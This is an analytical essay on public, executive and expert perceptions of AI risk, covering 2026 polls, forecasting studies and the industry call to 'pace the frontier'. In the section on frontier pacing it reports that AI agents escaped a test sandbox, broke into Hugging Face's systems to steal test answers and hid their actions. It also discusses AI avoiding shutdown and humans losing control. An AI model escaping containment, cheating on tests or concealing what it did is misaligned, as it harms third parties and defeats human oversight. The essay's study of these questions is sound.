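Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls with results by party, but in three of them most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. Party differences were small, about the same size as the worldview effects in earlier research. If there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, party explains 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in their answers to the three autumn polls and about 1 per cent in the January poll.

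The party gap was 10 points in January and at least 22 in the autumn, though part of that increase may come from differences between the questions. By the autumn, the pace of AI had also become a campaign issue, with the administration rejecting a slowdown and Democrats attacking it for resisting regulation. Cultural theory would predict a wider gap once each side knew which remedy it was being asked to accept, but party loyalty alone could also widen it.

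The CBS poll was the only one in which fewer than half of Republicans gave the worried answer. It asked what companies should do, and someone can think AI is moving too fast and still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps because of foreign competition. Quinnipiac also asked what companies should do, but its question mentioned evaluating safety, and the share who wanted companies to slow or stop was 22 points higher. The question also specified "powerful" AI systems, so the mention of safety may not explain the whole difference.

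The parties agree more about goals. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC poll, in which about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Similar shares of both parties said this, and the parties were also close on protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over environmental harm, which was Douglas and Wildavsky's original example, and over competition with other countries.

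The wording may explain some of the agreement on human control. People didn't have to say who should exercise that control or what they would give up for it. An individualist might imagine a company switching off its own system, while an egalitarian might imagine a public regulator forcing the company to do so. If so, the agreement could shrink once someone proposes a law.

### Whether worldview explains executives' views

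Just Capital, Charter and AXIS compared people by job, not by worldview, so the idea that executives worry less about AI because they are individualists or hierarchists is an untested inference. Still, it is possible to estimate how much of the difference individualism could explain.

In Just Capital's January 2026 survey, 90 per cent of corporate leaders and 66 per cent of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society. If opinions about AI are normally distributed, the average leader was about 0.87 standard deviations more favourable than the average member of the public. The four values in O'Shaughnessy's study together explained about 15 per cent of the variation in perceived benefit to society, equivalent to a correlation of 0.39. A correlation of 0.3 for individualism alone would therefore be a high estimate.

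With that correlation, leaders who were one standard deviation more individualist than the public would be only 0.3 standard deviations more favourable to AI, about a third of the actual gap. For individualism to explain the whole gap, the average leader would have to be more individualist than roughly 998 in 1,000 people. Individualism could contribute to the difference, but it is very unlikely to be the main cause.

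Individualism might matter more to the difference between executives and AI researchers if researchers, like the technology workers, are less individualist than the public. But the technology workers were also very favourable to AI, so something else evidently outweighed their lower individualism.

Executives' views on regulation don't suggest that they are strong individualists either. In the same Just Capital survey, they were more likely than the public to want closer oversight of AI than social media had faced. People who think regulations are almost always a waste of time would be unlikely to want that. The executives were less keen on taxing AI and on extended support for displaced workers, which fits individualism better, but could also be because their companies might have to pay for both.

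Even if executives turned out to be individualists, they might not have brought that outlook to the job. The social scientist Steve Rayner argued that worldviews belong to institutions and that people take them on and drop them as they move between roles. An executive might then play down a risk at the office and worry about it at home, and surveys that recruit people *as* executives would capture only the first attitude. Kahan doubts this, but proposes testing it by moving people between settings at random, to rule out self-selection, and seeing whether their perceptions of risk change.

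### Matching remedies to worldviews

If people doubt a danger because they dislike its remedy, offering a different remedy should make them more willing to consider the evidence. Kahan and colleagues tested this in an experiment where people read a newspaper article about a scientific report on global warming. One version of the report called for stricter pollution controls and another for more nuclear power, but the facts about warming were the same. Hierarchists and individualists were less inclined to dismiss those facts when the remedy was nuclear power.

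A larger study, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, involved 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Some read about geoengineering, meaning large technical interventions to cool the planet, before judging a study of climate change. Among these readers, people with different worldviews disagreed less about whether the climate study was valid. The readers were also slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group, which counts against the worry that a technical fix would make people complacent.

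Researchers could give executives the same evidence that an AI model had evaded human control and vary only the proposed remedy. One group would read that the government should license such models, and the other that developers should have to insure against the damage. If cultural cognition is at work, individualists in the second group should find the evidence more convincing than those in the first.

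The effect may be weaker among executives than it was with climate change, because the participants could accept geoengineering without having to pay for it. An executive whose company would have to buy the insurance may dislike that remedy as much as a licence, whatever their worldview. And a remedy that makes people take a danger seriously may not reduce it.

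## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and attempts to change them

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) found that experts think serious accidents and attacks involving AI are more likely than the public does, although specialists usually see less danger in a technology than the public. Its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent and the public 35 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

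The institute runs LEAP as a series of surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. LEAP also surveys superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions, most of whom are not AI specialists. The superforecasters' median was the highest of the three, at 70 per cent.

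### Why the public gave the lowest figure

Many plane crashes kill more than fifty people, and the forecasts cover more than twenty years. Forecasters most often expected the deaths to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Anyone who gives a low probability has to believe that power grids, banks and armies will probably use AI for decades without a single failure on this scale.

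The public may also have underestimated how a small yearly risk adds up. A constant chance of about 4 per cent a year reaches 62 per cent by the end of 2050, and a little under 2 per cent a year reaches 35 per cent. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. Superforecasters have practice in avoiding such errors, which could be why they gave a higher figure than experts who know more about AI.

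The experts expected the risk to vary over time, and gave even odds that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. That implies a roughly 31 per cent chance by then, almost as high as the public's figure for the whole period to 2050.

People can be concerned about a disaster that they think has only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The Norwich residents likewise ranked nuclear power differently on riskiness and on expected deaths. LEAP's result is therefore only weak evidence against dread as an explanation.

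The German academics saw less risk in AI than the public did, but they were rating the risk to themselves. They could feel safe and still expect AI to kill fifty people somewhere by 2050.

### How much of the disagreement is about speed

LEAP also asked experts to forecast a much larger disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's forecasts.

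| Catastrophe by… | Slow progress (%) | Rapid progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 2050 | 1 | 5 |
| 2100 | 2 | 10 |

A person's overall forecast for 2100 depends on these figures and on how likely they think rapid progress is. If progress must be either slow or rapid, and *p* is the probability that it is rapid, the overall chance of catastrophe in per cent is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 10 per cent likely would therefore forecast a 2.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, and someone who thinks it is 80 per cent likely would forecast 8.4 per cent. The second forecast is three times the first, even though both people agree on how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

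An executive who expects AI to remain an assistant and a researcher who expects it to overtake people could disagree about its risk for that reason alone. An ordinary survey would record this as a disagreement about danger. Explaining how a superhuman system might escape control would then do little to change the executive's forecast, because the executive doesn't expect such a system soon. Evidence about the pace of AI progress would be more useful.

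Differing expectations about the speed of AI progress can't explain every disagreement, though. Two people who accept the median expert's figures will both give forecasts between 2 and 10 per cent, so one forecast can be at most five times the other. A sceptic might think both rapid and slow progress are only a tenth as dangerous, putting the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent if progress is rapid and 0.2 per cent if it is slow.

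| Chance of rapid progress | Median expert's figures | Sceptic's figures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.28% | 2.52 |
| 80% | 8.4% | 0.84% | 7.56 |

If both people learn that rapid progress is much more likely than they thought, both become more worried, but the gap between them triples. News of faster progress could therefore widen the gap between people who disagree about what advanced AI would do.

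The groups also may not differ much over how fast AI will change the world. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, describes another Forecasting Research Institute survey, which covered economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. About 80 per cent of each group expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. If that is right, speed explains disagreements within these groups better than disagreements between them. Experts disagree widely about the speed and scale of AI's effects, according to a summary of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute later corrected that post because it had presented predictions of how the panel would judge AI's progress as if they were ordinary probabilities.

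One of LEAP's forecasts can serve as an early check on how fast AI is progressing. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion. Losses also depend on how well people defend themselves, so they are only an indirect measure of AI progress.

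In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting. They could consider an event that kills fifty people likely and a global catastrophe unlikely, partly because they expect the first to help prevent the second.

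They also disagreed about what should count as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI would be so involved in everything that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Part of the disagreement over that share may be about how to classify events such as a war in which both sides use AI.

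### Finance professors and security officials

A September 2026 poll of economists shows that "AI risk" can mean very different things. The Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026) opens with recent warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, then turns to the stock market. The centre, part of the University of Chicago's business school, asked its panel of finance professors whether the amount of money invested in AI puts the economy at risk, and whether the way AI companies fund one another increases that risk.

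In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Steve Kaplan of Chicago thought investment in AI probably created a risk to the economy, but that the expected benefits made it well worth taking. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed that the economy was at risk, because the biggest dangers are events such as wars that hit many industries at once. Neither discussed whether AI itself could become dangerous. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists named existential risk among the extreme outcomes that could affect growth.

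In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 87 per cent of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.

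Only one in four respondents thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050, but 87 per cent thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would lose control of AI within ten years. Many must therefore think that AI could escape human control without causing a global catastrophe. They may have been imagining something like a rogue program that spreads online and does limited damage.

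Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, describes this level as the risk they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. The report says elsewhere that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, but the 61 per cent includes people whose estimate equals their limit, and they may consider the risk just acceptable.

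These respondents were more concerned than we would expect if working for the government made people confident in its safeguards. The British government toxicologists, by contrast, were fairly calm about nuclear waste. The respondents also had little confidence that people could intervene. Asked whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits and restore safe behaviour, 48 per cent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 per cent thought it difficult or impossible. The perceived-control explanation predicts high concern among people who doubt they could control a system. However, more than 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most security officials. The survey's partner, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

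"Catastrophe" can also mean different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes. Those risks included environmental harm and inequality, which could be disastrous without killing a tenth of humanity, so the study's percentages can't be compared with LEAP's.

### Four months of argument

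If people disagree about AI catastrophe because they have different information, sharing it should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a persuasion tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, biology or other threats.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read other teams' arguments. They could change their forecasts throughout, and the institute offered prizes for both persuasive reasoning and accuracy.

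| Median forecast at the end, by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |

Months of discussion did little to close these gaps. The superforecasters gave much lower figures than the experts for both disasters, although superforecasters in LEAP gave a higher figure than experts for an event that kills fifty people. The two groups answered four years apart, but both may believe that AI will cause serious accidents and that people will stop most of them from becoming catastrophes.

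The participants had many threats to discuss besides AI, so they could not examine every argument about AI closely. It will also be decades before anyone can score a forecast for 2100, so both sides can easily keep their original figures.

Shorter-term forecasts from the same tournament can now be checked. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the long-term risk of catastrophe.

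### A search for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a smaller, more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which people work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. All the concerned participants were experts in the subject, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, discussed it online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

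The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', far more than the factor of five that speed could produce in the two-scenario example. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed mostly about what would happen once such AI existed, including how quickly any harm would follow.

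Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Each person estimated how likely an event was by 2030, and how high they would rate the long-term risk if it happened and if it didn't. The institute could then calculate how much closer the two groups expected their views to be once they knew the answer.

One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But on average, participants expected the answer to close only about one point of the roughly 20-point gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe incidents in July and August 2026 in which frontier AI models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real systems. These incidents are relevant to the crux, but a system that breaks out once may not be able to survive and spread.

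The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The forecasts were closer partly because this question covered more outcomes than extinction. But the sceptics evidently did not think AI was harmless, and they seem to have expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond, at least in this century.

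The institute concluded that the disagreement had more to do with differences in long-term expectations and basic outlook than with people failing to engage with each other's arguments, which mattered little. The sceptics, for example, thought anyone predicting an unprecedented disaster should provide very strong evidence, while the concerned group thought creating something more intelligent than humans was dangerous enough to shift the burden of proof. Someone of any political persuasion could hold either outlook, and neither is one of the cultural worldviews that Kahan measures.

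The experiment shows how hard it is to change the minds of people who already hold firm opposing views. It is much weaker evidence about people who have never considered the question, because it had only 22 participants and the institute selected them because they disagreed strongly.

### An hour at Harvard

People with less settled views may be easier to persuade. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

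*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave immediately before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies were left largely unimpeded. Each person chose one of seven ranges, and the averages were calculated from the midpoints.

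The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change because the median can only jump from one midpoint to the next. Most people (61 per cent) did not change their answer, while a third raised it and 7 per cent lowered it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up (%) | Moved down (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
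| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

The newcomers changed their estimates the most, which makes sense if they were hearing many of the arguments for the first time. The experts' average fell because two of the ten lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. Before the event, familiarity with the arguments was not significantly related to people's risk estimates. Afterwards, those who knew the arguments best tended to give lower estimates. Someone who surveyed the group only after the event might have concluded that knowing the arguments makes people calmer, when the difference had come from newcomers becoming more alarmed.

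However, the researchers asked about familiarity only after the talk, so people it impressed may have lowered their estimate of how much they had known before. The study also had no control group. The researchers were the evening's speaker and moderator, so some people may have given higher answers to please them, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the average change is too high.

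The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and even before the talk their median estimate was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given to a similar question in the AI Impacts survey. Executives who know little about these arguments may resemble the newcomers, but those with no interest in the subject may react differently from people who chose to spend an evening hearing about it.

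Confidence rose along with perceived risk, and it rose most among people who had known only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs rather than becoming confused. But an hour with one persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not the speaker is right. In the nanotechnology experiment, balanced information drove people with different worldviews apart. The Harvard survey didn't measure worldview, so it can't show whether the same arguments would work on a more politically mixed audience.

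### Warnings of extinction and concern about present harms

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether it does in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

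The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* found that the headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of one but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Whatever they had read, people remained much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about catastrophe. The AI researchers in the UCL and AI Impacts surveys similarly put misinformation ahead of extinction, though most participants in the Zurich study presumably were not experts.

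These experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Harvard survey, because they compared people who had read different headlines. They show that a warning can raise concern about the danger it describes, at least briefly, but not that it brings people with opposing views closer together. For that, the warning would have to raise concern more among sceptics than among people who are already worried.

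The results also weaken one reason for conflict between people who focus on extinction and people who focus on present harms, since members of the public can evidently worry about both. But survey participants can worry about a second danger without giving anything up, while a regulator that hires staff to test for dangerous capabilities may have fewer people left to investigate biased hiring software, even if everyone involved thinks both problems are serious.

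## Calls to slow frontier AI in 2026

After eight weeks of debate, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration still gave very different odds of an AI catastrophe. But in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies, including several top executives, asked for the same safety measure without saying how likely they thought a disaster was.

### From the July statement to the White House accord

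*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short public statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed. They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They say society may need "the option to buy time", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

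The signers include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence; and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Shortly before the statement came out on July 28, OpenAI disclosed a serious security breach. During a cybersecurity test, its models escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the test answers. According to ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), about 700 AI agents took part and tried to hide what they had done.

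The warnings grew sharper in September. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". (Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers intend.) Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, also supported Coxon and saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

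On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But the July signers wanted an international effort because no country would want to slow down alone, and they had not asked for a pause. Bessent's objection would still apply if China refused to join, or joined and cheated.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on September 12, four days after Bessent's remark. The essay proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, to check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with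 authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access. He said pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads the rival developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

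The government responded more fully on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including independent oversight by company boards and checks by outside evaluators, but President Trump described it only as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start".

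### Agreeing on a measure but not on the danger

The July statement is an example of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a 1995 article, called "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a particular decision without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. For example, people may pass a law to protect an endangered species, some because they think nature has value in itself and others because the species might one day yield a medicine.

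The comments that signers left with *Pacing the Frontier* show a similar range of reasons.

| Signer | Reason for signing |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | Companies are in a "deadly race" that none will leave alone |
| Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI | Society might not be ready for AI that exceeds the best people |
| Dawn Song, Meta | AI agents can already find and exploit software flaws |
| Christian Ryan, Anthropic | An effort with US support would protect the liberties of the free world |
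| John Schulman, Thinking Machines | Everyone should know that companies may need to coordinate |

The technology writer Venkatesh Rao supports pacing for almost the opposite reason to Gao's. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how people can agree on a measure when they disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, that developing the tools for a slowdown costs 0.05 units and reduces the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, and that a long pause costs 5 units and halves the probability. The table shows the expected harm that each measure prevents, minus its cost.

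| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Developing the tools | A long pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05 | 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 |
| 20% | 2.00 − 0.05 = +1.95 | 10 − 5 = +5 |

Both people should support developing the tools, even though one thinks catastrophe is twenty times as likely as the other does. They should disagree about the pause, which is worthwhile only for someone who puts the chance above 10 per cent. Measures with small downsides are therefore easier to agree on, and a call to develop tools could attract far more signers than a call to stop work.

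With these figures, however, the tools are worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 per cent. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, whose median was 0.12 per cent, would need another reason to support them, such as fear of cyberattacks. People also disagree about how much harm a slowdown would do. Someone who agrees with Bessent that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead may consider a slowdown extremely harmful and reject it even if they think disaster is likely.

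Sunstein also described the reverse, where people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Most people favour racial equality, for instance, but are divided over affirmative action. "Pacing" risks becoming such a principle. To Amodei it means allowing enough time for safety work while progress continues, but others who want to slow frontier AI would first stop its development. The July statement leaves open who would decide to slow down, on what evidence and for how long. Signers who gave different reasons for wanting the tools might well disagree about when to use them.

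### Why builders sounded more alarmed than buyers

The corporate leaders in Just Capital's surveys, most of whose companies only buy and use AI, worried more about misinformation and misuse than about loss of control. Amodei, whose company builds AI, warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. By contrast, in the British chemical survey, the managers of the company making the products were calm.

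The contrast comes partly from how the two groups expressed their views. The buyers answered pollsters' questions, whereas the builders volunteered their warnings, and executives who aren't alarmed have less reason to write essays about AI risk. The 1,386 signers may also be a minority of the staff at companies that employ many thousands of people.

The people building AI are not pessimistic about it in general. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he would probably have called it a net positive in Just Capital's survey. The business leaders buying AI might have sounded more worried if someone had asked them about self-improving AI.

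Some difference probably remains, possibly because builders see things that buyers don't. They work with unreleased models and watch AI take over parts of their jobs. In June, Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing most of the new code in its codebase. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and works at Google, called the recent pace "a shock" when he signed the July statement. Buyers are further from the technical work, which could put them in what Donald MacKenzie calls the certainty trough, where people who use a technology have fewer doubts about it than the people who build it.

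But being close to a technology doesn't always make people worry, as the chemical managers show. Whether it does may depend on what they see. Chemical managers could watch safeguards work on substances whose effects toxicologists had measured. Pachocki and Hubinger say nobody has yet found adequate safeguards for the systems their companies hope to build.

Outsiders could reply that insiders are too impressed by their own work. Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI and cybersecurity, told ABC News that existential risk gets far more attention than its likelihood deserves. Das thinks shortages of computing power and good data will limit how much models can improve. Outsiders have less reason to exaggerate the importance of the newest models, though they may also know less about them.

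Recent incidents explain the timing of the warnings well. Amodei says the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face made a slowdown seem necessary. Amodei argues that the agents in that attack were not very capable, but that more capable ones with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

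The incidents explain the gap between builders and buyers less well, because everyone could read about them. Chief executives outside the AI industry also became more concerned about AI between the summer and October, according to the survey Peck described. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from comparing the builders' warnings in September with surveys of buyers from earlier in the year. The incidents are also imperfect evidence about AI products in ordinary use, because the companies had removed safeguards for the tests, according to ABC11.

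Competition gives builders another reason for alarm. Suppose each of two companies would gain most by racing while the other slows, and lose most by slowing while the other races. Each is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race, even if both would rather slow down together. A promise to slow down doesn't solve the problem unless each company can check that the other is keeping it, which is why Amodei's plan begins with evaluators inside the companies.

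This account fits the perceived-control explanation. A company that buys AI can usually cancel the contract, but the head of a frontier company can stop only that company's work and may expect rivals to carry on. Experts outside the companies also take this competitive pressure seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT study, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They placed competitive dynamics among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm over the next five years, alongside dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information.

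But competitive dynamics was not among the five risks that the experts thought had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes even after practical precautions. Perhaps they thought precautions could reduce competitive pressure. Or they may have thought competition makes other dangers worse but is rarely catastrophic by itself.

Competition can also serve as an excuse, since a company that says it cannot stop alone does not have to explain why it continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So Anthropic has a choice despite the competition. It continues partly because Amodei thinks it can build AI safely and would rather not leave the work to authoritarian states.

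The same essay shows how someone can feel little control over the race but a good deal over the technology. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". March and Shapira found that managers generally think this way. Builders and buyers may therefore differ less in their confidence in their own decisions than in whether they depend on their competitors' decisions.

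The least flattering explanation is that warnings are good for business. They make a company's products sound powerful and its leaders responsible, and any strict rules that follow may be harder for small rivals to meet. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In its leaked prospectus, it described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

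Self-interest can't explain everything, though. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. The July signers included Sutskever and Schulman, whose younger companies could lose out if rules protected the largest developers. Companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, so the wording of a prospectus is weak evidence of their motives. Musk's company sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, but that hardly explains why Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, also agreed.

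An executive can also sincerely worry about a danger and still prefer the solution that helps their company. If commercial interest matters, executives should favour rules that burden competitors and resist rules that burden their own companies. It's impossible to tell from their statements alone whether they do, because they could support "pacing" either way.

### The critics

Many critics of the companies want more safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but asks why the company that is winning the race should help write the rules. Karpf's concern is who holds power over AI, which would matter even if Amodei's fears were completely genuine.

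On November 18, the day before Anthropic's public offering, the Center for AI Safety organised a harsher attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public, and has weakened its own safety pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the offering still raised more than $81 billion, and the statement had over 1,000 signers by November 24.

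This was another incompletely theorized agreement. Nate Soares, whose book predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone, signed, as did several leaders of groups that campaign for a pause. So did Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to develop faster. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) mentions Verdon alongside Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the doom-laden questions in the AI Impacts survey, also signed.

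People who fear extinction and people who fear a monopoly can both object to Anthropic's growing power. But the statement doesn't include a rule for Anthropic to follow, and its signers would struggle to agree on one, because some want governments to stop frontier development and others want them not to intervene. Some signers also run or invest in AI companies, so commercial interests could influence them as well as Anthropic.

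Amodei's second essay drew criticism from people who accept that the danger is great. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have American companies resume, but no faster than they needed to stay ahead.

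Bessent, Amodei and Lifland all want to keep China from winning a race to superintelligence, but they disagree about how long safety work will take, how large the American lead is and whether China would make a deal. A country with a two-year lead that needs one more year for safety work can slow down alone. If it needs ten years, it must either accept the danger or persuade its rival to slow down too.

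### Support for specific measures

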